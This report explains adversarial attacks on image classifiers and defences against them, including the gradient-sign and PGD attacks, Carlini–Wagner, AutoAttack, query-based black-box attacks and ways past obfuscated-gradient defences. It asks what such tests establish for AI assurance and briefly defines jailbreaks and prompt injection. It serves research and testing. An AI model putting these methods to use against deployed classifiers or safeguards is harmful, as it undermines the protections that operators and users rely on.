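# Adversarial attacks and defences for vision and language models as evidence for AI assurance

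## What adversarial testing is and what assurance asks of it

Adversarial testing is a deliberate search for inputs or training data that make an AI system fail. By 2004 researchers had shown how to get spam past simple statistical filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found a general method for fooling image classifiers. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Some developers now run such tests before they release a model.

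The standard example comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, in which Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A neural network that sorted American road signs into 17 types then labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph taken from fixed positions and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. The same network had labelled 91% of its ordinary test images correctly, and it labelled this sign correctly every time before the stickers were added.

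The network is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The stickered sign is an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. The attack was targeted, because the researchers chose the speed-limit label in advance; an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. It was also a white-box attack, because they used full knowledge of the network to compute the sticker pattern. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. The researchers had built the classifier themselves, so the trial provides little evidence about any car on sale.

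### Sampling and searching

In an ordinary test of a classifier, the tester collects a sample of images like those the system will meet and counts the right answers to estimate average performance. The 91% above is an estimate of this kind. Sampling is poor at finding rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the tester would almost certainly be unable to tell it from a system that never fails.

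An adversarial test searches. The tester starts from an image, works out which small change would push the model furthest towards a mistake, makes that change and repeats. A limit on the size of the change keeps the exercise honest. This limit is the perturbation budget, usually written ε. Carlini and colleagues express the quantity the tester is after as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

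Here *x* is an image, *y* is its true label, *f* is the classifier, *d* measures the distance between two images, and *L* is the loss, a score for how wrong the answer is. The formula takes the highest loss among all versions of each image within distance ε, then averages those losses over the images. If *L* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the result is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong under at least one permitted change.

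A few hundred samples will estimate an average quite well, but sampling can't establish the "max", and computing it exactly is infeasible for most networks. Testers therefore run an attack and use the worst input it finds. A weak attack misses bad inputs and makes the model look more robust than it is, so any robustness figure from an attack is an upper bound on the true one.

Not every failure needs an attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test set from 15 kinds of everyday damage to images, among them fog, snow, motion blur and compression, each at five levels of severity. Their measure is an average over the kinds of damage:

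$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

where *c* is a corruption drawn from the set *C*, with no reference to the weaknesses of the particular classifier. Even this milder test uncovered something that clean images had hidden. Between the AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks the error rate on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, yet the accuracy that networks lost when the images were corrupted had hardly improved.

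A rotated image that fools a model is an adversarial example if someone picked the rotation because it breaks the model, but a natural failure if someone just bumped the camera. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) showed that plain rotations and shifts fool good classifiers, and that a tester can search for the worst of them. The line between the two kinds of failure is therefore less firm than Advai's *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques* suggests. That case study, by a company that sells adversarial testing, separates them by whether a person could have guessed the failure. It classes trouble with a foggy or rotated image as a natural vulnerability, and failure after a minor and unexpected change as an adversarial one.

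Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful adversary tries to break a system and cannot, this is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness will not break it either. The inference is sound for accidents that fall within the changes the adversary was free to make. Thick fog usually falls outside them, since it alters an image far more than a small ε allows. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports how a classifier performed on the corruption benchmark after adversarial training, which means training on attacks generated against the model as it learns. The classifier beat the ordinary one overall but did much worse on fog and altered contrast. Adversarial tests therefore do not replace tests for bad weather.

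### The threat model

Calling a system "robust" conveys little without a description of the attacker. A threat model provides one by stating the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources, and what changes the attacker may make. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence itself. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often impossible to refute, or trivial to refute because an unrestricted attacker could swap the whole image for another.

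An attacker may want to cause any error or one particular error. A malware writer, for example, wants a detector to classify malware as harmless and gains nothing if it flags harmless software as malware.

An attacker's knowledge of the target ranges from white-box to black-box, with grey-box cases in between, such as knowing the network's design but not its trained weights. Carlini and colleagues hold that the tester should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, where the method is public and only the key is secret. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack, and they consider a test without one "of very limited utility". Withholding details of a system protects it less than one might expect, because adversarial examples that fool one model often fool others. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds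 an adversarial example on a substitute model and tries it on a system they cannot inspect.

An attacker's access is separate from their knowledge. Placing the stickers, for example, required access to a street. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attackers who control some of the training data, the model's parameters, its source code or the inputs it receives in use from those who can only send queries.

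For images, researchers usually define the allowed change with a norm, a formula for the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each pixel value separately, so a budget of ε = 4/255 lets the attacker shift each value by at most four steps on the usual colour scale of 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm measures the overall size of the change, and ℓ0 counts how many pixels differ. The budget is small so that the right answer stays the same. If a person still sees a stop sign, any other label is an error. Other fields need different limits; for example, an attacker disguising malware may change the program by any amount, provided it still does its damage.

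Carlini and colleagues concede that these norms are a poor match for real attacks, but defend the norms as a minimum. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a model fooled by tiny pixel changes will almost certainly be fooled by something more realistic too, while a model that withstands tiny pixel changes may well be fooled by stickers.

The last factor is the attacker's resources. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists computational effort beside knowledge and the perturbation budget as part of an attacker's capability. For black-box attacks, effort is usually measured in queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool an image classifier, so a test that stopped after fifty would provide very little evidence of robustness.

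Researchers judge a defence only against the threat model its designers state. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to resist ℓ2 changes no larger than 1.5. An attack measured in ℓ∞ would be useful research but would not count as breaking that defence. This rule is fair to the designers, but it offers little reassurance to someone about to deploy the system, because the system can still be attacked in ways the threat model excludes, and such an attack may mean that the threat model was the wrong one.

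### The NIST classes of attack

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks into four broad classes by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's aim and what the attacker controls.

| Class | Usual stage | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Use | Alters an input so that the model gives a wrong output |
| Poisoning | Training | Tampers with training data or with the model's parameters |
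| Privacy | Use | Extracts information about the training data or the model |
| Misuse | Mostly use | Gets a generative model to produce what its owner has restricted |

The classes overlap because evasion and poisoning are methods, while privacy and misuse are aims. An attacker can, for example, poison a model in order to misuse it later. One form of poisoning plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Misuse matters for generative models, which produce text or pictures. Its best-known method is the jailbreak, an input a user writes to get a language model to produce what its developer forbids. In prompt injection, someone attacks the user by hiding instructions in a web page or document, and the model follows them when it processes the text.

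From here on, this report covers evasion and poisoning. It counts jailbreaks and prompt injections as evasion because they also use inputs crafted to attack a finished model. It leaves out privacy attacks, which are more about what a model leaks than whether it works.

### What the numbers measure

Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 95%. An attacker then alters each image within a stated budget, and the classifier labels 600 correctly. Its robust accuracy under that attack and budget is 60%.

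The same experiment can give different attack success rates, depending on what is counted. If the 600 images classified correctly under attack were all among the 950 classified correctly before it, the attacker turned 350 right answers into wrong ones, so the rate is 350 out of 950, or 36.8%. Eykholt and colleagues counted this way, leaving out any image that the classifier misread before the attack. Counting every wrong answer under attack gives 400 out of 1,000, or 40%, but includes 50 errors that the attacker did not cause. If the attack was targeted and only 190 of the 950 images ended up with the chosen label, the rate is 20%.

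Clean accuracy should be reported alongside the other two because defences often lower it. Suppose a defence raises robust accuracy from 60% to 70% but cuts clean accuracy from 95% to 85%. If all errors are equally harmful, the defence is worthwhile only when more than half of all inputs are attacks. If errors under attack are much more harmful than ordinary ones, it can be worthwhile when attacks are rarer. How the two kinds of error compare depends on the use rather than the classifier.

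Robust accuracy is also an average over images, even though it uses the worst change the attack could find for each one. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the samples that are easiest to attack. The figure is of little help if those samples are, for example, the stop signs.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so it matters how many tries the attacker gets. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method had scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring method had drawn 392 answers to each forbidden request and submitted the most promising one for judgement, while the other had drawn only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at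 least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. They also sent forbidden requests without any jailbreak to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers highly random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, with a slightly different way of judging success.

A test also needs a judge to decide whether an answer counts as harmful, and the judge is usually another program. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which attacks succeed exactly half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. Because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems, the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, and one system wrongly looks safer than the other. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots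 and other machines, makes the general point that success rates from different threat models cannot be compared directly, yet much of the published literature invites that comparison.

### Assurance and the question it raises

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems, and warns that no single technique will be enough. The work often results in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The ISO/IEC standard (2011), since replaced by a newer edition, required such a case to contain a top-level claim, an argument, evidence and the underlying assumptions. When the claim concerns safety, the case is called a safety case. In *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain that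 the method, developed for aircraft and nuclear plants, fits AI badly because developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and a supplier may update the model without the knowledge of the firm that relies on it. Attack results may therefore no longer describe the model in use a few months later.

A threat model is an assumption in an assurance case. Robust accuracy of 60% might be acceptable for a system that reads signs on a fenced test track, where strangers cannot reach the signs, but far too low on a public road. The fence is then part of the operational boundary, the stated conditions under which a system may be used because it has been shown to work in them. Advai proposes setting such boundaries from the points at which adversarial tests make a system fail, but acknowledges that the tests are not exhaustive.

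A successful attack is easier to interpret than a failed one. One adversarial example within the stated budget refutes the claim that no such example exists, and no amount of later testing can restore that claim for that model. The example does not show how common such failures are or whether anyone would bother to cause them. Carlini and colleagues remark that real attackers may have little financial motive to make self-driving cars misread signs.

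A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", meaning that a defence is truly effective only if no attack can beat it, but a tester can report only on the attacks that somebody tried. How strongly a failed attack supports a defence depends on how good the search was, which the tester is badly placed to judge. For language models, Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, there are prompts that will trigger it. They still think testing before release is worthwhile because it can close off many routes of attack and raise the effort an attacker needs, but they suggest that organisations in high-stakes settings may also need other measures.

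The evidence on both halves comes from laboratory experiments, mathematical proofs, physical trials and contests in which people compete to break a system. Records of real attacks and surveys of practice show what criminals and companies do, and a few firms have published case reports of their own testing.

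## Laboratory attacks on image models

Biggio, Corona and colleagues, one of the two groups that found the general method in 2013, were mainly worried about malware. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, presented that year (the online copy dates from 2017), they attacked a detector that scores each file and flags it as malicious if the score is above zero. The attack uses the gradient, a list of numbers giving how fast the score rises or falls as each feature of the file changes. The attacker takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, recomputes the gradient and steps again. If the file has moved further than a set distance from the original, the attacker pulls it back to that distance.

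The paper tests the attack on malicious PDF files, using detectors that count keywords. The attack could only add keywords, because removing them tends to break the file. Against a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, 5 to 10 extra keywords got almost any malicious file through. An attacker who trained a copy of the detector on only 100 files, with labels obtained from the real one, did almost as well as an attacker with full knowledge of it. In a small image experiment, a linear classifier reads an altered handwritten 3 as a 7.

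Neural networks at first looked much harder to fool. Their scores were nearly flat around most malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, the attack worked far better on the networks too. Anyone who had run only the plain attack would have wrongly concluded that the networks were robust. Later researchers repeatedly made this mistake, and much of the work on stronger attacks has aimed to avoid it.

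The other group worked on images from the start. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that gives an image a label of the attacker's choice:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here *r* is the change, *l* is the chosen label, and the last condition keeps all *m* pixel values in the valid range from 0 to 1. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large neural network, so the researchers minimised a weighted sum of the size of *r* and the loss for label *l*, and searched for the weighting that gave the smallest successful change. They got AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, to label many kinds of pictures "ostrich" after an average change of 0.0065 per pixel value, which is less than two steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

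They also compared these adversarial changes with random noise on handwritten digits. Accuracy was still 51% when the noise was so strong that people could hardly read the digits. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

Which group produced the first adversarial examples depends on what one counts. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history by members of the malware group, credits that group with the first adversarial examples on handwritten digits against nonlinear models. But the group's 2013 paper used a linear classifier for the digits and nonlinear models only for PDFs.

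### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Some researchers had instead blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity, and Szegedy and colleagues had described adversarial examples as rare pockets of inputs that random sampling would seldom hit.

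Take a linear score, the sum of each pixel value *x<sub>i</sub>* times its weight *w<sub>i</sub>*. Changing the pixel values by *η<sub>i</sub>* shifts the score by the sum of *w<sub>i</sub>η<sub>i</sub>*. If no value may move by more than ε, the attacker gets the largest shift by moving every value the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

$$\eta_i=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_i w_i\eta_i=\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\epsilon\,m\,n$$

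where *n* is now the number of pixel values and *m* the average size of a weight. The shift grows with *n*, although no single value moves by more than ε.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each value by a weight of size 0.01 and adds the results to get a score, and an attacker changes each value by 1/255, one step on the colour scale. If every change moves the score in the same direction, the score shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the changes have random signs, most of them cancel, and the typical shift is √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015. The aligned changes have 388 times the effect, but a person would see no difference between the two altered images. If the score is the log-odds of a two-way classifier, a shift of 5.9 can change the output from 95% probability for the right answer to 95% for the wrong one.

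A neural network is not linear, but close to a given image its loss is approximately so:

$$L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\sum_i \eta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

where θ stands for the network's weights. The gradient now does the work that the weights did in the linear case, and the same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

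The method takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, using standard training software. With ε = 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This is a large change, but people can still read the altered digits because the originals are almost pure black and white. For a linear classifier that only separates 3s from 7s, the method finds the exact worst-case change, and it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

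### Projected gradient descent

FGSM extends a straight-line approximation across the whole budget. Where the loss curves, one big step can end somewhere harmless even though a worse input lies nearby. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

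$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size α is usually well below ε. The symbol Π is the projection, which for an ℓ∞ budget clips each pixel value to within ε of the original. After a fixed number of steps, the attacker starts again from another random point inside the budget, and keeps the worst input from all the runs.

Restarts matter because a single run of projected gradient descent (PGD) can stop at a local maximum where the loss is relatively low. To see how much they matter, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images. The local maxima were far apart but had similar loss values, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does.

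Measured accuracy falls when the attack uses more computation. A digit network trained to resist attack kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a similarly trained network kept 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Testing the CIFAR-10 network only with FGSM, which takes one step, would have overstated its robustness by about ten percentage points.

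### The Carlini–Wagner attack

In 2016, defensive distillation appeared to defeat the attacks then in use, cutting their success rate from 95% to 0.5%. The defence trains a second network on the graded outputs of a first one, in a way that makes the second extremely confident. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the defence worked only because of this confidence. The network's raw scores, which its last layer turns into probabilities, had grown about eightyfold. As a result, the winning probability rounded to exactly 1 in ordinary computer arithmetic and the gradient rounded to exactly 0, so most earlier attacks had no gradient to follow.

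Their attack goes back to the smallest successful change, but works on the raw scores *Z* instead of the probabilities. It minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x+\delta)_i-Z(x+\delta)_t,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

where δ is the change and *t* the label the attacker wants. The difference inside the brackets is positive as long as some other class outscores *t*, and reaches zero when *t* draws level. A positive κ makes the attack continue until *t* leads by that margin. The constant *c* balances the two terms. If it is too small, the change stays tiny and fools nothing, and if it is too large, the attack succeeds with a bigger change than it needed. A binary search finds the smallest *c* that works. To keep pixel values valid, the attack writes each one as (tanh *w* + 1)/2, which cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, and optimises *w*.

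Of seven loss functions the attack could minimise, the best produced changes about a third the size of those produced by the worst, which was the one earlier papers had mostly used.

The attack succeeded every time against distilled networks for digits and for CIFAR-10. It needed somewhat larger changes than on undistilled networks, an average of 2.2 rather than 1.76 for the digits, so distillation gave very little protection. Carlini and Wagner also made Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value, which is the single step of 1/255 in the worked example.

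PGD needs a perturbation budget in advance and reports only whether it found a failure within that budget for each image. The Carlini–Wagner attack reports the size of the smallest change it found that makes the model fail on each image, which is more useful when nobody has decided how much change to tolerate. This distance is an upper limit on the smallest change that would cause a failure, since a better search might find a closer one. The attack is typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks, but takes no more than a few minutes per image.

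### AutoAttack

By 2020 a researcher testing a new defence could choose the attack, the loss, the step size and the number of steps, and a poor choice made the defence look better than it was. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its usual loss. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with the same settings for every model. The defence fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

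| Component | How it searches | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, usual loss | PGD that adjusts its own step size | No step size to tune |
| APGD, rescaled loss | The same search, aimed in turn at nine likely wrong labels | Works however large the raw scores are |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class | Often succeeds where gradients mislead PGD |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help | Needs no gradients |

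APGD starts with a step of 2ε, so it explores widely at first. At set checkpoints it counts how many recent steps raised the loss. If fewer than three quarters did, or if the highest loss has stopped rising, it halves the step and goes back to the best point so far.

The rescaled loss deals with the problem that had made distillation look strong:

$$\frac{\max_{i\neq y}Z_i-Z_y}{Z_{\text{1st}}-Z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

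Here *Z<sub>y</sub>* is the raw score of the true class, and *Z*<sub>1st</sub> and *Z*<sub>3rd</sub> are the highest and third-highest raw scores. Multiplying every score by 100 changes neither the model's decisions nor this ratio, so inflated scores no longer flatten the gradient.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced the FAB attack. Each restart begins at a random point whose distance from the original image is half the size of the smallest successful change found so far. This concentrates the search where a smaller change could be found.

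Croce and Hein ran the package on 49 published models that contained no random element. For 48 of them it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 the gap exceeded ten percentage points. The individual results show why one attack is not enough. One network had 89.48% accuracy under APGD with the usual loss but 0.00% with the rescaled one. Another lost no accuracy to FAB but fell from 79.28% to 20.44% under Square Attack. Square Attack also did better than any of the three gradient-based components on a digit network from Mądry's group. That makes the conjecture about PGD less reassuring, though it doesn't refute it, because the conjecture covered only attacks that use gradients.

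AutoAttack misses some failures, and Croce and Hein recommend it only as a minimum test. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, cites a later attack, Margin Decomposition, that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. A fixed package also cannot adapt to a particular defence. That work has needed an expert, and researchers have started to test whether AI agents can do it. Talluri describes a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and others in which the best agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. A stronger language model broke 54% and 21% respectively. These are early figures, and agents available in late 2026 will probably do better.

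### Attacks without access to the model

Most people who might want to attack a commercial system can't see its weights, but they can develop an attack using another model and hope that it transfers. When Szegedy and colleagues fed adversarial images of digits made for one model to another, the second model misclassified between 2% and 87% of them, depending on the pair.

An attacker can raise the success rate by training the substitute on the target's own answers. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attacker sends the target a few inputs, trains a substitute on the labels it returns, uses the substitute's gradients to generate more informative inputs, and repeats. After 800 queries, adversarial examples made on the substitute fooled a model hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time. Both models read handwritten digits,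 a much easier target than photographs. The substitute can also be a different type of model from the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression, a simple linear method, could both serve as substitutes for every type of model tested except decision trees.

Transfer attacks are weaker than direct attacks, and a poor substitute model can make them nearly useless. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack, and seven steps of PGD cut its accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%. The same attack reduced accuracy only to 64.2% when computed on a separately trained copy with the same defence, and to 86.0% when computed on an ordinary network. If a transfer attack fails, the cause may well be the substitute.

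If a model returns a score for each class, an attacker can search for an adversarial image without using gradients. Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by covering the image with vertical stripes, each moving the pixel values up or down by the full ε. It then picks a square at a random position, sets the change inside it to plus or minus ε in each colour channel, and queries the model. It keeps the square if the true class's lead over its nearest rival has shrunk, and discards the square otherwise. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. On ordinary photograph classifiers, the attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries than the best comparable attack of the time. It is also a good check on gradient-based tests, because if it beats PGD, something is wrong with the gradients.

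Some systems return only a label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, showed how to estimate a gradient even then. Their attack begins with any image that the model already gets wrong, however different it looks from the original. A binary search between that image and the original finds a point right on the boundary, where the label flips. The attacker then adds many small random changes *u<sub>b</sub>* to this point, notes for each whether the model errs, and computes

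$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

where *B* is the number of random changes, δ sets their size, and φ is +1 if the model errs and −1 if it does not. Changes that lead to errors count positively and the others negatively, so the average points roughly in the direction where errors lie. The attacker steps that way, searches back towards the original for the boundary, and repeats, getting closer each time. An older method, Boundary Attack, threw away every random change that failed, which wasted much of what the attacker had paid for in queries.

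Queries are the main constraint on all these methods, and the operator has some control over them. Chen and colleagues note that a service can limit the rate of queries or flag many nearly identical images. But rate limits alone do little. Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time, so the 800 queries for a substitute model would take less than half a minute.

### Why such inputs exist

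If the linear argument is right, adversarial examples should transfer between models, because models trained on the same task learn similar weights and changing an input in the same direction causes errors in all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by making adversarial digits on a deep network and testing two simpler models on them. When the deep network and a nearly linear classifier both misclassified an example, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a model that responds only near particular points, and so is much less linear, the figure was 54.3%.

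*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) concludes that the assumption behind the linear explanation of adversarial examples is false. Many image networks consist of very many linear pieces joined together, and the paper computes exactly where the pieces meet along a line from one image to another. The line to an adversarial image crossed many of these boundaries, and FGSM directions tended to cross more than random ones did. The paper's conclusion seems too strong, because a curve made of many short pieces can still be almost straight. Carlini and Wagner found that the raw score of the target class rose almost in a straight line on the way to their adversarial images (the correlation was above 0.9). The result does rule out that the network is literally linear around the image, and the advantage of PGD over FGSM is further evidence against this.

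The worked example also has a gap, because it holds the average weight at 0.01 however many pixels there are. If a model for larger images spreads the same total weight over more pixels, *m* falls as *n* rises and the aligned shift stays the same. High dimension makes aligned changes much stronger than random ones, but it does not by itself make them strong enough to change the answer.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that images contain faint patterns that help to predict the class but that people do not use. A network trained for accuracy learns these patterns along with features people do use, such as ears and wheels, and an attacker can alter the faint patterns without a person noticing.

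"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) describes a main experiment in which the researchers relabelled a whole training set. They took each CIFAR-10 image, say a dog, made a small adversarial change so that a trained network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". To a person, the resulting images look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The researchers then trained a new network only on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. When they had chosen the wrong labels at random, the new network got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

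In a second, more convincing version, every class received the label of the next class in a fixed order, so learning from the images' visible content would consistently give the wrong answer. The new network still classified 43.7% of normal photographs correctly, so it must have learned from the small changes. This would also explain transfer, because different networks trained on the same kind of data pick up the same faint patterns.

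Preetum Nakkiran replied in the same year with *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran built adversarial changes that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and repeated the relabelling experiment with them. This time the new network learned nothing useful about real photographs. So some adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data and others exploit quirks of a single model. A developer may be able to remove a quirk by retraining, but a model that ignores a useful pattern will probably lose some accuracy on clean images.

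*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* gives a geometric account compatible with both. Suppose a model gets 1% of copies of an image wrong when random noise of size σ is added to every pixel value, and the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat. The nearest error is then only 2.3σ from the original in the ℓ2 norm, while the noisy copies are about 388σ away for an image with 150,528 values. On this account, close errors need no special cause, and a developer can remove them only by making the error rate in noise extremely small.

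### Existence and frequency

Whichever explanation is right, a successful attack proves that a failure exists within the budget, even if the attack needed full access to the model. It provides almost no evidence of how often such inputs will occur in use.

In the linear example, the score must move by about 2.9 to flip the classifier that was 95% sure. Random noise of one step per pixel value typically moves it by 0.015, so chance would have to produce a shift some 190 times the usual size, which for practical purposes never happens. But the same classifier fails every time against someone who knows its weights and can write to the image file. A system with a robust accuracy of 0% can therefore run for years without trouble if nobody attacks it, and it would be a mistake to treat that figure as a failure rate in a risk calculation.

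The doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025) goes further and finds that the common robustness metrics are poor indicators of performance against real adversaries. It also reports that adversarial examples often take little computation, which gives attackers an advantage over defenders. However, an attacker must also be able to deliver the example to the model. All the image attacks described above set pixel values directly. Someone who uploads a file to a website can do that, but someone standing beside a road has to make a change that still works after a camera captures it.

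## Laboratory tests of defences for image models

A developer can train a classifier to resist attacks, clean each image before classifying it, or try to detect attacked images and reject them. Training has held up under testing much better than cleaning or detection.

### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed training on adversarial examples in 2014, and Mądry's group gave the method its standard form in 2017. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

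$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

People call this a minimax problem because the attacker searches for the most damaging change δ (the inner maximum) and the developer searches for weights that minimise that damage (the outer minimum).

The training software runs a short PGD attack on each image in a batch, using the current weights. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, keeping their original labels. Because the weights have changed, it runs a new attack for the next batch. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten PGD steps of 2/255 each within a budget of 8/255, and estimated that each training iteration took about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. They also used a popular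 variant called TRADES, whose loss balances performance on clean and attacked images.

PGD only approximates the inner maximum. If the attack used in training is weak, the network learns to resist only that weak attack.

### Purification and detection

Purification tries to undo adversarial changes before an image is classified, using a generative model, a network that has learned what ordinary images look like. PixelDefend, which Song and others published in 2018, searches within ε of each incoming image for a more probable one and passes that to the classifier. If adversarial changes make an image improbable, the search should undo them. The classifier needs no retraining. Song and others reported that a classifier defended only by PixelDefend reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at a budget of about 8/255.

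Detectors identify attacked images by a trait that distinguishes them from ordinary ones. Roth and others (2019) add random noise to an image and measure how much the model's raw scores change. Scores for ordinary images usually change little, while adversarial images are often so close to a decision boundary that noise pushes them across it. Roth and others reported detecting 71.4% of attacks.

### Obfuscated gradients

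In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obscuring the gradients that attacks follow, and the team defeated six of these completely and one partially.

A gradient can fail because the defence includes a step with no usable slope, such as rounding, or because the defence runs such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to nothing on the way back. PixelDefend has the second problem. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence forwards, but when they computed the gradient they swapped in a simpler function that behaves similarly. A purifier *g* returns an image close to the one it received, so the simplest stand-in is a function that changes nothing:

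$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

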